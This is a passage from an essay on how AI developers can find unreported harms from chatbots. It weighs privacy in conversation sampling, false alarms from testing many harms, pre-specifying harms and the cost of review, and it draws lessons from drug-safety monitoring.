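Reading randomly sampled conversations intrudes on people who never complained and may have told a chatbot something they have told nobody else. Automated reviewers that return only counts intrude less, but humans can't easily check the counts. Asking for consent is more respectful, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* notes this problem with its emergency department study, which required written consent from most patients. A reasonable compromise would be to use automated counts for everyone and let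 humans read only the conversations of people who agreed.

Searching widely also produces false alarms. A company that tests 200 possible harms at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 10 apparent findings even if its product is harmless. Acting on a false alarm could take away a chatbot that helps people. Drug regulators therefore treat an unusual pattern as a reason to investigate and require better evidence before they ban anything.

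Researchers can also fool themselves by defining a harm after seeing the data. Seven of the eight cases in the 1971 DES study were the same patients who had made Herbst suspicious, so the study wasn't a fully independent test of his idea. Later studies confirmed it, but many suspicions that begin this way are wrong.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend stating in advance who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. These rules could prevent some false precision, but a strict list of harms would exclude those that nobody has imagined. To look for those too, researchers can search half the data without a list and test whatever they find on the other half.

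The hardest objection to searching for unreported harms is that it takes resources away from known problems. In the sampling example, reviewers find one harmful conversation in every 10 flagged ones they read, compared with one in every 50 unflagged ones. A team that wants to help as many identified users as possible this week should read the flagged ones. At £150 per participant, the study of companion chatbots would cost about £640,000 in payments alone, which a company could spend on fixing known faults.

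But some of these methods take little staff time. Weber and colleagues' staff typically needed one minute to screen a record and eight minutes to report a confirmed case. At that pace, the 200 reports took about 40 hours of work. An AI developer could start by randomly selecting one in every twenty conversations it gives its reviewers, and planting a few faults among them.
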